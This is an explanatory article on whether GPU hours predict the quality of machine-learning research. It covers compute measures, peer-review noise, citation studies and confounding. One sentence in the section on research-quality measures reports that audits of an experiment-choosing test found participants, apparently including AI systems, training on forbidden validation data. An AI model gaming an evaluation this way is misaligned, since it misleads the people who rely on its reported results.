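# Whether GPU hours predict the quality of machine-learning research

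## What GPU hours count, and how research quality is judged

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip, first built to draw images, that carries out thousands of arithmetic operations at once. Machine-learning researchers use GPUs to train and test their models. A GPU hour is one GPU reserved or used for one hour, so eight GPUs held for a hundred hours make 800 GPU hours. Cloud companies bill by this unit and universities ration time on their clusters by it, which makes it a convenient measure of a machine-learning project's size. People then easily come to treat it as a sign of how much research a group did, or of how good the research was.

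Funders who hand out time on shared clusters have to guess which projects will use it well. Reviewers may take a long list of hardware as a sign of thoroughness. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), a study of papers on large general-purpose models, links the question to how institutions allocate resources and who can take part in such work. Forecasters of AI progress want to know how much faster research goes when researchers get more compute (computing power and its use) for their experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well people and AI systems choose experiments, treats skill at choosing them as a multiplier on compute, so doubling a researcher's skill has the same effect as doubling the speed of the hardware.

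Much of the disagreement about whether GPU hours predict quality comes from people counting different things on both sides of the comparison.

### Hardware, hours and arithmetic

"Compute" can mean at least four quantities. Hardware available is the number and type of GPUs a group could use. Hours reserved are the number of GPUs times the hours a user held them, which is what a cloud bill records. Hours busy are the reserved hours during which the GPUs ran anything. FLOP (floating-point operations) are the individual additions and multiplications on real numbers that the chips carried out, and FLOP/s is the number carried out per second.

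A reader can usually work out from a published paper what hardware was used, but little else about the computing. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, studied language-processing papers and multiplied the number of GPUs each paper named by their peak speed (about half of the papers named no GPU that they could identify). They call the product reported hardware capability and distinguish it from consumption. It leaves out running time, so a paper that used eight GPUs for an afternoon gets the same value as one that used the same eight for three months.

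Busy time can overstate how much of a GPU's capacity a program uses. Programmers usually read it from NVIDIA's monitoring software, which labels it "utilization". NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines this as the percentage of the last sampling period, at most a second long, during which one or more kernels (programs running on the GPU) was executing. A kernel that uses a small part of the chip, or that spends most of its time waiting for data, can therefore produce a reading of 100%. People who estimate FLOP use the same word for the share of the chip's peak arithmetic rate that a program achieves. It is best to keep "utilisation" for the share of peak and to call NVIDIA's measure busy time, which Jaffe and Sherburn ration in their experiments.

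With utilisation in that sense, the conversion from hours to arithmetic is one line. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by a research institute that tracks the computation behind AI systems, gives it in essentially this form:

FLOP = number of GPUs × seconds × peak FLOP/s per GPU × utilisation

Eight NVIDIA A100 chips running for 100 hours use 800 GPU hours, or 2.88 million GPU seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second (312 TFLOP/s). If the chips average 40% of peak, they perform 2.88 × 10⁶ × 312 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations (FLOP). If they are idle for a quarter of the reserved time, they must average 53% of peak during the other 600 GPU hours to average 40% overall.

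If the same group used 800 hours on H100s, the next generation, it would do roughly three times as much arithmetic in the same number of GPU hours. The table uses peak speeds for 16-bit numbers and assumes 40% utilisation throughout. The A100 and V100 speeds come from *H100 white paper*.

| GPU | Peak speed (TFLOP/s) | FLOP in 800 GPU hours | GPU hours needed for 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | about 5,600 |
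| A100 | 312 | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | about 2,200 |
| H100 | 989 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | about 700 |

One H100 hour is equivalent to about 3.2 A100 hours or 7.9 V100 hours, so comparing raw GPU hours between papers from different years is close to meaningless without correcting for the chip.

This correction can also introduce errors. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for the H100, twice the figure in the table, because it assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the multiplications in a network with a suitable pattern of zeros. Epoch AI considers sparsity relevant only to running a finished model, not to training one. Number format makes an even bigger difference. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the H100's peak is 67 TFLOP/s, about a fifteenth of its 16-bit rate. Epoch AI and chip makers count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but some measuring tools count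 it as one, which halves the total.

The amount of computation also depends on utilisation, which authors rarely report and estimators mostly have to assume. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, puts large distributed training runs at 30–50% of peak. In Epoch's own trials with image-recognition networks on single GPUs, utilisation ranged from 30% to 75%. The guide also cites a subjective estimate of 10% for people who do not try hard to optimise, and most of the few doctoral students Epoch asked said they just start training and wait. At 10% to 50% utilisation, the 800 A100 hours above could represent between 9 × 10¹⁹ and 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

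The assumption that utilisation is equal across chip generations is also often wrong. Many programs spend their time moving data rather than multiplying, and the H100 moves data to and from its memory only about one and a half times as fast as the A100. These programs gain far less from the newer chip than the peak speeds suggest. FLOP are therefore a better measure than GPU hours of how much computation somebody did, and GPU hours are a better measure of how much scarce machine time they used, but neither measures what they learned.

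### The final run and the runs before it

When a paper does give GPU hours, they often cover only the training run that produced the model in the paper. When OpenAI announced its image model iGPT-L, it put the training at roughly 2,500 V100-days, or 60,000 GPU hours, which Epoch AI converts to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP by assuming 30% utilisation. Epoch AI counts the operations used to train the final version of a system. This is sensible for comparing models, but it leaves out the small trial runs, failed settings, crashed jobs and abandoned ideas, where a good part of the research happened.

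At the companies with available estimates, the omitted part is the larger one. Epoch AI finds that final training runs make up a small share of R&D compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. It also concludes, from media reporting, that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. University groups may divide their hours quite differently, and the ratio may also vary between projects.

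Exploratory experiments also use the hardware less efficiently than final runs, and Epoch AI points to waiting between runs, failed jobs and debugging as causes. Suppose a group spends 800 A100 hours on its final run at 40% utilisation and 4,000 hours on everything before it at 20%. The final run is then 17% of the GPU hours and 29% of the FLOP. A reader who sees only the 800 hours cannot tell whether the group found its method on the second try or the two-hundredth. Even the full 4,800 would not be enough to tell, because an hour lost to a bug adds as much to the total as an hour spent ruling out a plausible idea.

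### Measures of research quality

Nobody can measure research quality directly, so studies rely on stand-ins, and the choice among them affects the answer.

Reviewers' scores are the earliest measure of a paper's quality. At a machine-learning conference, typically three or four researchers read and rate each submission before anyone else has used the work, and usually without rerunning the experiments. After the scores and some discussion, the conference accepts or rejects the paper. That decision doesn't distinguish a barely accepted paper from the best paper of the year.

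Citations come later and from many more people. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) use them but warn that they do not represent adoption in industry, use in public policy or value in teaching. In *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) note that a field's popularity can drive citation counts regardless of the quality of the work. Citations are also spread unevenly. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) followed 1,527 submissions to the 2023 ICML conference for sixteen months. The average was 14.7 citations, a quarter of the papers had at least 11, and one had 979. Analysts therefore often take the logarithm of citation counts or use a citation percentile. The percentile ranks a paper among papers from the same field and year, which removes much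 of the advantage of being older or in a busy field.

Awards go to a handful of papers chosen by a few people, so they provide no information about the great majority. Replication, in which another team repeats the experiment and checks whether the result holds, comes closest to testing whether a claim is true, but a true claim can be trivial. The papers that used the most compute are also the ones that the fewest groups can afford to replicate. Adoption by other researchers tests usefulness, but slowly, and it depends on timing and on whether the inventors released working code. It is also a poor measure of solid negative results, which may save other groups thousands of GPU hours but give them no method to adopt.

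A score on a fixed task is the most comparable measure, because everyone gets the same problem and a program grades the results. But somebody else picked the problem, so the score leaves out the skill of finding one worth solving. Contestants can also raise their scores without doing better research. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the final test data away from whoever is choosing the experiments and audit each attempt afterwards. The most common violation they found was training on data reserved for checking progress, which every task forbids.

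### How noisy reviewers' scores are

In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence chaired NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and tested how consistently its reviewers judged papers. They sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two committees working independently. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 25.9%. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on 37.5% (2 × 0.25 × 0.75), so the reviewers did only somewhat better than chance.

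People mostly remember the experiment for another figure, that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. That estimate is imprecise because the committees accepted only 43 and 44 papers. Cortes and Lawrence give a plausible range of 38% to a little over 60% for the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept.

They then looked for the source of the disagreement in the roughly 6,000 individual scores, on a scale of 1 to 10. Their model splits each score into three parts:

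score = *f* + *b* + *e*

Here *f* is the quality of the paper as all its reviewers see it, *b* is one reviewer's general leniency or harshness, and *e* is that reviewer's private opinion of that paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After removing leniency, shared judgement and private opinion contribute about equally, which is why Cortes and Lawrence say that half of the variation in scores is subjective. The shared judgement may still be wrong. They observe that two committees that picked papers by the number of references would agree very well.

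Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence compared the scores with citations, measured on a logarithmic scale. For the 414 accepted papers the correlation was 0.05, with a standard error of about the same size, so there was no detectable relation. Reviewers' ratings of each paper's likely impact had a slightly higher correlation with citations, at 0.16. Their stated confidence in their own reviews had the highest, at 0.25, perhaps because clear papers make reviewers confident and also attract citations. Among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, quality scores and citations correlated at 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at ranking strong ones. Some of the difference may be due to selection, since accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a correlation shrinks when one variable hardly varies. Reviewers also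 missed some large successes, including a rejected paper that collected more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from repeating the experiment at NeurIPS 2021 with 882 papers. The two committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, compared with 35.1% if decisions had been random. Again, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by the other committee. The committees agreed least on which papers to highlight. One picked 29 for talks or special mention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Conference awards are even more selective, and they are probably not much more repeatable. In a survey by the same organisers, co-authors disagreed about the relative merits of their joint papers about a third of the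 time.

Later evidence is less direct. In *The Review Lottery*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, Huang (2026) uses public scores to estimate that two committees at the ICLR conference would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. This estimate comes from a simulation, because no ICLR papers were reviewed twice. When Huang tested the simulation's main version against the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, it underestimated disagreement, giving 21.9% when the committees had split on 26.6% of the papers that reached a decision. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) compares individual reviewers' scores for the same ICLR 2023 paper. It reports correlations between pairs of scores ranging from 0.24 for reviewers who reported low confidence to 0.49 for those who reported the highest confidence, who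 were only a tenth of all reviewers.

The link between scores and citations is also weak in newer papers. Hoepner and colleagues found correlations of 0.09 to 0.10 for accepted papers at NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023, and of 0.12 to 0.19 at ICLR from 2018 to 2023. Even a correlation of 0.19 corresponds to under 4% of the variation.

Su and colleagues tested whether authors could predict their own papers' citations better than reviewers. Before reviewing began at ICML 2023, researchers with several submissions ranked their own papers. Among accepted papers, authors' top-ranked papers averaged 27.4 citations and their lowest-ranked 13.8. Sorting the same authors' papers by final review score gave a smaller gap, 25.6 against 17.6, that was not statistically significant. Much of the difference between the two methods comes from a single paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first and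 reviewers scored below the same authors' other submissions. In a comparison across 280 authors, that paper adds about 3.5 citations to the average of whichever group contains it, and without it the two methods would look about equally good. The evidence for authors' rankings is stronger among rejected papers, where their top-ranked papers averaged 12.4 citations and their lowest-ranked 6.4, compared with 10.0 and 9.2 when sorted by review score.

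Random noise in review scores makes the correlation between GPU hours and quality look weaker than it is. In the 2014 experiment, the two committees' average scores for the same paper correlated at 0.55. If reviewers' errors are unrelated to compute, that much noise multiplies the correlation by the square root of 0.55, or about 0.74. A true correlation of 0.40 would then appear as about 0.30 in a study based on review scores. Such noise does not create a correlation where none exists, but bias can. If reviewers favor papers that used large clusters, scores will rise with GPU hours even where quality does not.

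### Four meanings of "predicts"

The word "predict" is also ambiguous. The claim that GPU hours predict research quality may mean any of the following.

- *Correlation across projects*: projects that used more GPU hours tend to be better.
- *Added explanatory power*: GPU hours still help to tell good projects from bad ones after topic, team and year are known.
- *Improvement within one project*: as a given project uses more hours, its results get better.
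- *Causal effect*: if somebody gave a project more hours and changed nothing else, its quality would rise.

R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for. To measure how much explanatory power GPU hours add, statisticians fit a model with topic, team and year, then add GPU hours and see how much R² rises. This increase, the incremental R², can be tiny even when the association is real. Among the language-processing papers Chen and colleagues studied, ten times the reported hardware capability was associated with a citation percentile 3.52 points higher after adjustment for topic and other characteristics. Yet including capability raised R² by only 0.0042, so knowing about the hardware would barely help someone pick out the influential papers.

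The six projects below are invented to pull all four meanings apart. Quality is on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Project | Topic | GPU hours | Quality at half the hours | Final quality | Final quality, had the team had half the hours over the same weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parsing | 100 | 31 | 40 | 41 |
| B | Parsing | 200 | 35 | 46 | 45 |
| C | Parsing | 300 | 33 | 40 | 40 |
| D | Language-model training | 900 | 58 | 70 | 69 |
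| E | Language-model training | 1,000 | 55 | 64 | 65 |
| F | Language-model training | 1,100 | 60 | 70 | 70 |

Across all six projects, GPU hours and final quality correlate at 0.96, but only because language-model projects use more compute and get higher marks. Topic alone accounts for 95% of the variation in quality. Adding GPU hours accounts for no more, because within each topic the best-fit line between hours and quality is flat.

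Within every project, however, quality rose by about ten points between the halfway mark and the end. The team's thinking caused this improvement. The last column, which no real study could observe, shows that the projects would have ended up equally good on average with half the GPU hours spread over the same weeks. A team leader watching the log would mistakenly conclude that the hours were improving the work, because hours and quality increased together.

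The correlation between GPU hours and research quality can also understate how much compute helps. If groups use more compute on harder problems, extra hours may help every project while the correlation across projects is zero or negative. Similarly, the patients who take the most medicine are seldom the healthiest, even when the medicine helps them.

The meaning of "predict" that matters depends on who is asking. A reviewer comparing two papers on the same topic needs to know how much explanatory power GPU hours add, and a strong correlation across the whole field doesn't help them. A funder with spare GPU hours to give away needs to know the causal effect of the next few hundred hours, not of the first few. Studies of published papers can't easily measure that effect, however many papers they include, because hardware isn't assigned at random. Well-funded groups have more of it, and so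 do groups working on fashionable topics or ambitious problems.

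## Compute and the reception of published papers

Testing whether GPU hours predict a paper's reception requires knowing the hours, but published papers rarely give them. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* provides the most direct evidence of this. Yuexing Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers on foundation models (large general-purpose models), and the first authors could state the GPU hours for 281 of the papers. Hao's team also had a language model search the PDFs, and it failed to find the GPU hours in 88.6% of cases, the number of GPUs in 59.7%, and the type of GPU in 48.3%.

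Some of this gap may come from the search rather than the papers. The team asked the language model directly for the number and type of GPUs, but for running time it asked for any passage that mentioned GPU time, under the label "inference time". Two researchers also read the papers themselves, and Hao and colleagues write that they found GPU hours in 249 of them. These are almost certainly the papers that lacked GPU hours, because 249 is 88.6% of 281, which matches the missing rate, and the counts given for GPU numbers and types also match their missing rates. That would leave 32 papers that gave their hours.

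The survey's figures are also rough. A paper's GPU hours are the number of GPUs multiplied by the average running time of a single GPU, both of which authors reported from memory. Authors also had to decide for themselves whether to count failed runs.

Even the description of hardware in a published paper is often incomplete. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues compared the number of GPUs reported in the PDF with the number the author gave in the survey. The survey number was higher for 65 papers (46.4%), the same for 54 and lower for 21. Respondents explained that they had left some experiments out of the paper, or had used several clusters and described only the one that ran most of the experiments.

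Chen and colleagues, whose study of language-processing papers is the largest on this question, considered measuring GPU consumption but gave up. They read the relevant passages of 240 papers that reported using GPUs and found some indication of consumption in only 92 (38.3%). These papers reported different things, such as running time, number of runs or token count, and converting them to GPU hours would have required guessing the missing information. The large studies of compute and reception therefore use hardware rather than GPU hours as their measure of compute.

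### What conferences ask authors to report

Conferences differ in how much they ask authors to report about compute. Hao and colleagues compared the author checklists and reviewer instructions of eight conferences. NeurIPS asks for the compute used in each experiment, an estimate of the total, and whether the whole project, including failed experiments, needed more compute than the experiments in the paper. ICML asks for the amount of compute and type of hardware. ICLR and COLM, a newer conference on language models, don't require any of this, though authors may mention it in a statement on reproducibility. The four language-processing conferences share the most detailed checklist.

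The reviewer instructions at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML don't specifically mention computing resources. COLM asks its reviewers to remember that most researchers lack access to large clusters, and to accept some small-scale results even though a few will fail to hold at larger scale.

Hao and colleagues observe that conferences with stricter requirements tend to have higher reporting rates. Reporting has also improved. Chen and colleagues could identify a GPU model in about 30% of papers from 2020 and 57% from 2025. They could identify both the model and the number of GPUs in 15% of the 2020 papers and 49% of the 2025 papers. But researchers have mostly responded to the checklists by listing their hardware.

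### Hardware and citations in language-processing papers

Chen and colleagues collected 13,921 papers from the main programmes of ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, three leading language-processing conferences, published between 2020 and 2025. A language model extracted the GPU names and numbers. The researchers had annotated 400 papers by hand as a check, and against these the model scored 0.88 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and invented entries and requires the name and the number to be right. For each paper they then calculated

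capability = the largest value of (number of GPUs × peak speed per GPU) among the configurations the paper reports

A paper that trained a model on eight A100s and tested it on one has a capability of 8 × 312 = 2,496 TFLOP/s. The measure counts only the largest configuration, to avoid counting the same machines twice. The median capability rose from about 91 TFLOP/s in 2020 to 1,248 in 2025, the peak speed of four A100s.

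Chen and colleagues had both the GPU model and the number of GPUs for 5,360 papers. They analyzed citations only for the 2,194 of these that were from 2020 to 2023 and had complete data. The date range gave every paper some time to collect citations. Their main outcome is a paper's citation percentile among papers on the same topic from the same year. If a paper ranks *r*-th from the bottom among *n* papers, its percentile is (*r* − 0.5)/*n*, so the most cited of 50 papers is at 0.99.

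In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most hardware capability received 27–32% of the citations. They would have received 20% if hardware and citations were unrelated, so they got roughly one and a half times their share. The same papers accounted for 83.9–89.9% of all reported capability, but comparing that figure with their citation share is slightly misleading. The group was chosen for its hardware, and a few papers use enormous clusters, so it was bound to account for most of the capability.

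The results are much the same for highly cited papers. Among papers in the top fifth for hardware capability, 14.5% were in the top tenth for citations, compared with 9.1% of the others. This ratio of 1.59 isn't negligible, and it stayed between 1.49 and 2.14 when Chen and colleagues moved the cut-offs. But 85.5% of the high-capability papers weren't highly cited, and the same figures imply that about 70% of the highly cited papers came from the four-fifths with less hardware.

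These comparisons do not adjust for topic, and some topics both need more hardware and attract more citations. Chen and colleagues therefore fitted regressions that compare papers from the same conference and year, and adjust for 29 topics, the number of authors and the number of organisations. One set of regressions included capability, and another included the number of GPUs and their age separately. "Ampere" is the generation of NVIDIA chips that includes the A100.

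| Outcome | Ten times the capability | Ten times the number of GPUs | Ampere or newer instead of older chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation percentile within topic and year | +3.52 points | +4.57 points | +4.16 points |
| Citation percentile from OpenAlex | +1.26 points (not significant) | +1.96 points (not significant) | +2.02 points (not significant) |
| Citations, logarithmic model | +18.8% | +24.7% | +15.0% |
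| Citations, expected count | +61.2% | +69.3% | +31.0% |
| Chance of being in the top 10% for citations | +3.84 points | +4.41 points | +2.17 points (not significant) |
| Chance of an award | +0.86 points (not significant) | +1.33 points | −0.25 points (not significant) |

The main estimate of 3.52 points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.27 to 5.77. The second row uses percentiles from OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research papers with its own field classifications. With these percentiles, the estimate is about a third as large, with an interval of −0.46 to 2.98. Capability raised R² by 0.0009, compared with 0.0042 for the main percentile. One likely reason is that papers at these conferences are already near the top of a broader field, which leaves less room for differences between them.

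The weak OpenAlex result shouldn't be given too much weight, because it didn't recur when Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on Findings papers, which the same conferences accept for a companion series rather than the main programme. Across 1,620 Findings papers, a tenfold increase in capability was associated with rises of 4.6 points in the main percentile and 4.0 points in the OpenAlex percentile. The OpenAlex rise was more than three times its standard error. For the main percentile, capability raised R² by 0.0071, slightly more than in the main programme but still under 1%.

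The two middle rows differ because the logarithmic model better describes a typical paper, while the expected count depends heavily on the few papers with hundreds or thousands of citations. The gap between 18.8% and 61.2% suggests that hardware has more to do with whether a paper becomes highly cited than with whether it gets eight citations instead of six.

Awards are harder to study because only 111 of the 5,357 papers in that analysis won one. Total capability had no clear relation to winning, but in a regression designed for rare outcomes, papers with ten times as many GPUs had 1.71 times the odds of an award (interval 1.19 to 2.44). Newer chips made no detectable difference. Award committees may like large experiments, or the best-equipped groups may do better work, but 111 awards are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

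### Hardware and acceptance at conferences

Published papers have all passed review, so they can't show whether compute helped them get accepted. Hao and colleagues tried to find out, but their descriptions of the result are hard to reconcile. The abstract of their October 2025 preprint links compute with national funding and citations. *Chasing Compute*, on the project's website, links it with funding and the acceptance of individual papers, in a sentence that doesn't mention citations. The preprint's introduction goes further and associates GPU access with higher acceptance rates at eight conferences.

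The body of the preprint doesn't support that claim. Hao and colleagues started with 34,828 papers accepted at the eight conferences between 2022 and 2024, and used keywords to select 5,889 on foundation models. Only ICLR publishes its rejected and withdrawn submissions, so the data could not show acceptance rates by hardware at the other seven. The comparison group is 613 rejected or withdrawn ICLR papers according to the main text, but the appendix implies 628, which is also the number needed to reach the study's total of 6,517.

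On average, the rejected papers used fewer GPUs, with lower total peak speed, and had fewer authors. Hao and colleagues also report that the distributions for accepted and rejected papers are very similar, which is more informative because one or two very large projects could create or remove a difference in averages. Accepted papers in the study used a median of four GPUs but a mean of 46, with a standard deviation of 933. If that mean covers roughly a thousand papers, its standard error is about 30 GPUs.

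Hao and colleagues also removed 123 rejected papers from the comparison group because those papers appeared elsewhere in the data after resubmission to another conference. This avoids counting papers twice, but it excludes rejected papers that were good enough to get in somewhere else. If those papers had more hardware than other rejected ones, removing them makes accepted papers look better equipped. The evidence that compute helps a paper get accepted is therefore weak, and the sentence on the website is stronger than the results justify.

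Hao and colleagues found that citations correlated only modestly with the number of GPUs and more strongly with TFLOPs, by which they mean the hardware's peak speed, not the amount of arithmetic performed. This measure is close to what Chen and colleagues call capability. Hao and colleagues studied more papers but give less statistical detail than Chen and colleagues do.

Their analysis relates hardware to average citations at academic and industrial institutions and describes no adjustment for topic or year. Year matters because they counted citations in March 2025, when a paper from early 2022 had had almost three years to collect them and one from December 2024 had had three months. Averages also hide most of the variation between individual papers, so hardware may predict a single paper's citations very poorly even when the trend among institutions is clear. Chen and colleagues found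 a more consistent relation with the number of GPUs than with their generation, and nobody has yet explained why the two studies differ.

### Whether a low R² means that compute hardly matters

The incremental R² of 0.0042 is low enough to rule out some popular uses of compute as a signal, but it doesn't show that compute makes almost no difference.

Hardware is close to useless for predicting which papers will be cited. The part of hardware capability that topic, year, conference and team don't explain has a correlation of 0.065 with citation percentile, so it accounts for only 0.42% of the variance. Reviewers' scores predict the citations of accepted NeurIPS papers about as badly. If two papers were alike except that one had ten times the hardware, the better-equipped paper would be cited more about 54% of the time, given an expected gap of 3.5 percentile points and a typical spread of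 nearly 30.

But R² depends on how much hardware varies as well as on how much it matters. For a single added variable,

incremental R² = (slope² × variance of the variable that the controls leave unexplained) / variance of the outcome

The citation percentile has a standard deviation of about 29 points, and the slope is 3.52 points per tenfold increase in capability. An incremental R² of 0.0042 then implies that the unexplained part of log capability has a standard deviation of about 0.53, or a factor of 3.4. A typical paper therefore had about three times as much hardware as similar papers, or a third as much. With the same slope and twice the spread on the logarithmic scale, R² would be four times as high. A gap as wide as that between a doctoral student with one GPU and a company with a thousand hardly occurs in this sample.

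R² is also a poor guide to rare outcomes. Tenfold higher capability was associated with a 4.04-percentage-point higher chance of being among the 5% most cited papers. That is a large change relative to the average chance of about 5%, yet capability raised R² by only 0.0085. The contrast is sharper for awards, where the number of GPUs had an odds ratio of 1.71, but the number and generation of GPUs together added only 0.0018 to R² in the linear model on the same data.

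The other variables don't explain much either. In a subset of 2,077 papers, topic, conference, year and team structure together accounted for 9% of the variation in citation percentile. Adding the authors' earlier citations, the team's publishing experience, the visibility of their institutions and the way they collaborated raised this to 13%. These additions explained about ten times as much as capability did, but 87% of the variation remained unexplained, so citations are hard to predict from the information available when a paper is published.

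This evidence doesn't establish that compute causes citations. An R² this low is compatible with a worthwhile effect, no effect, or even a harmful effect masked by some other advantage.

### Selection and confounding

Looking only at accepted papers can hide a relation between compute and citations that exists among all submissions. Suppose large hardware and strong ideas occur independently and equally often, and a conference accepts every paper with at least one of the two. The citation counts below are invented, and those for rejected papers are what the papers would have received if published.

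| | Large hardware | Small hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Strong idea | 30 citations, accepted | 20 citations, accepted |
| Weak idea | 15 citations, accepted | 5 citations, rejected |

Large hardware adds ten citations to a paper, whether its idea is strong or weak. Across all submissions, papers with large hardware average 22.5 citations and the rest average 12.5, a difference that matches the true effect. Among accepted papers, the difference falls to 2.5, because papers with small hardware are accepted only if their ideas are strong. A researcher who studied only published papers would therefore underestimate the benefit of hardware by three-quarters.

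This distortion arises only if reviewers favour compute. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025), in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, argue that they do, and that demands for large-scale experiments make papers too expensive for most university labs. Their argument concerns the field's incentives, and they do not measure reviewers' decisions. Accepted and rejected ICLR papers have similar distributions of hardware, which suggests that any such preference is modest, at least at that conference. Findings papers offer a partial check because they come from a less selective track. They show a slightly steeper relation between capability and citations, but the difference in slopes is well within what chance could produce, and Findings papers have also passed review.

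Institutions are a more serious problem and probably bias the result in the other direction. Chen and colleagues found that papers with at least one author from industry reported 84.8% more capability than other papers from the same year, conference and topic. Large companies also have well-known researchers and press offices, which bring citations regardless of the hardware used. Varoquaux and colleagues point out that many university labs now depend on ties with industry to get compute at all. Such a lab gains hardware, visibility and collaborators at the same time, so a regression can't easily separate their effects on citations.

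In the subset with extra measures of authors and institutions, adjusting for those measures lowered the estimate for a tenfold increase in capability from 3.13 to 2.74 percentile points. Adjusting for the release of code, data or similar materials lowered it to 2.65. The small drop is some evidence that reputation doesn't explain the whole relationship. But past citations measure reputation only roughly, and the data don't cover how ambitious a project was or how many experienced engineers helped with it.

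Released materials are hard to adjust for. A group with many GPUs can train a model and give it away, and others then cite the paper because they use the model. If compute leads to citations this way, adjusting for the release removes part of the effect of compute. Whether use of the model is a sign of the paper's quality is a separate question.

Chen and colleagues rank papers within their topic and year. Reported computing capability is highest in areas such as language-model agents and models of computer code, so without this adjustment the popularity of those areas would be mistaken for an effect of compute. But the adjustment also removes any benefit that comes from compute letting a group enter those areas, and that benefit may matter to a department head who wonders whether buying GPUs will raise the department's profile. The topic labels are also broad. A language model assigned each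 paper one topic from its title and abstract, so a paper that tries to train a new model and a paper that analyzes an old one can end up in the same category.

### Work done through paid interfaces

Many researchers now send text through an API (a programming interface, usually with a charge per token) to a model running on a company's computers, and analyse the answers. Such a project may use a great deal of processor time, but the researchers have no GPU to report and no way to find out how many GPU hours the company used for their requests.

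Hao and colleagues found that 48.7% of foundation-model papers mainly studied models in use rather than their training. Meta's Llama models, which researchers can download, were the most widely used, followed by closed models such as OpenAI's GPT series. In their survey, they asked for API spending separately, in dollars, which is sensible because outsiders cannot convert it to GPU hours.

Chen and colleagues treat papers without a reported GPU as missing data rather than as zero, which avoids recording an expensive API study as having used no compute. But their results therefore don't cover such studies, including any that became famous without using local hardware. Leaving these studies out could raise or lower the correlation. Chen and colleagues expect the problem to matter less for their citation results, which stop at 2023, than for trends in recent years. It will be larger in any study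 that repeats the analysis with papers from 2025 and 2026.

Papers that omit their hardware may differ from those that report it. Chen and colleagues checked whether industry authors or international teams were more likely to report it. After they adjusted for year, conference and topic, these and similar characteristics added at most 0.0013 to R², so companies don't seem unusually likely or unlikely to report their hardware. The check can't show whether the papers that omit their hardware used very much or very little of it.

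### What measurement error does to the correlation

Random noise in the compute measure weakens the observed correlation between compute and quality, as does noise in review scores. A short formula gives the combined reduction.

Let *x* be the true compute and *y* the true quality, and suppose a study records *x* + *u* and *y* + *v*, where the errors *u* and *v* are unrelated to each other and to the true values. The covariance, which measures how far the two quantities move together, is the same with or without the errors. The variances are larger, because the errors add to them. The reliability of a measure is the true variance divided by the recorded variance, so 1 means no error and 0.5 means that half the recorded variation is noise. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, which gives

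observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of compute measure × reliability of quality measure)

If the true correlation is 0.4 and both measures have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.2. The share of variation explained drops more steeply, from 16% to 4%.

A reliability of 0.5 for reported hardware is plausible. On a logarithmic scale, the most arithmetic a project could have done is its hardware's capability plus its running time. If running times vary as much as hardware does, and independently of it, hardware accounts for half the variation in the total. The reliability could be lower if groups with few GPUs run them longer to compensate. Reviewers' average scores at NeurIPS had a reliability of about 0.55, and citations may be no better as a measure of quality.

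If both reliabilities are 0.5, applying the formula in reverse to the result from Chen and colleagues raises the correlation from 0.065 to 0.13, and compute would account for 1.7% of the variation in quality instead of 0.42%. For the true share to be 10%, both reliabilities would have to be about 0.2, meaning that four-fifths of the variation in each measure was noise. Random error can therefore hide a modest relation between compute and quality, but it would have to be extreme to hide a strong one. The calculation is rough because adjusting for topic and year removes real differences in compute but not the errors, which makes the adjusted measure less reliable.

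Random error in the compute measure also shrinks the slope, multiplying it by the measure's reliability. A reliability of 0.5 would turn a true difference of seven percentile points into the 3.5 that Chen and colleagues found. Random error in the outcome makes the estimated slope less precise but does not change it on average.

Some of the errors are systematic, though. Many authors in Hao's survey had used more GPUs than their papers reported. If every paper left out the same proportion, the correlation on a logarithmic scale would be unaffected, but if the largest projects left out the largest proportion, the reported differences in hardware would be smaller than the real ones and the slope would be too steep.

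### The missing study of GPU hours

A limited search of preprints since June 2025 found no study that relates the GPU hours a project used to its review scores or citations. The closest studies, by Chen and colleagues and by Hao and colleagues, analyse hardware instead.

Hao's survey has some of the necessary data, with self-reported GPU hours for 281 papers, but the results in the preprint concern the number of GPUs and their peak speed. An analysis of the hours might be inconclusive anyway, because the margin of error on a correlation across 281 papers is about ±0.12, so a correlation as small as 0.065 would be indistinguishable from zero. The respondents were also volunteers, whom the team recruited through mailing lists and social media and paid with a gift card for each response.

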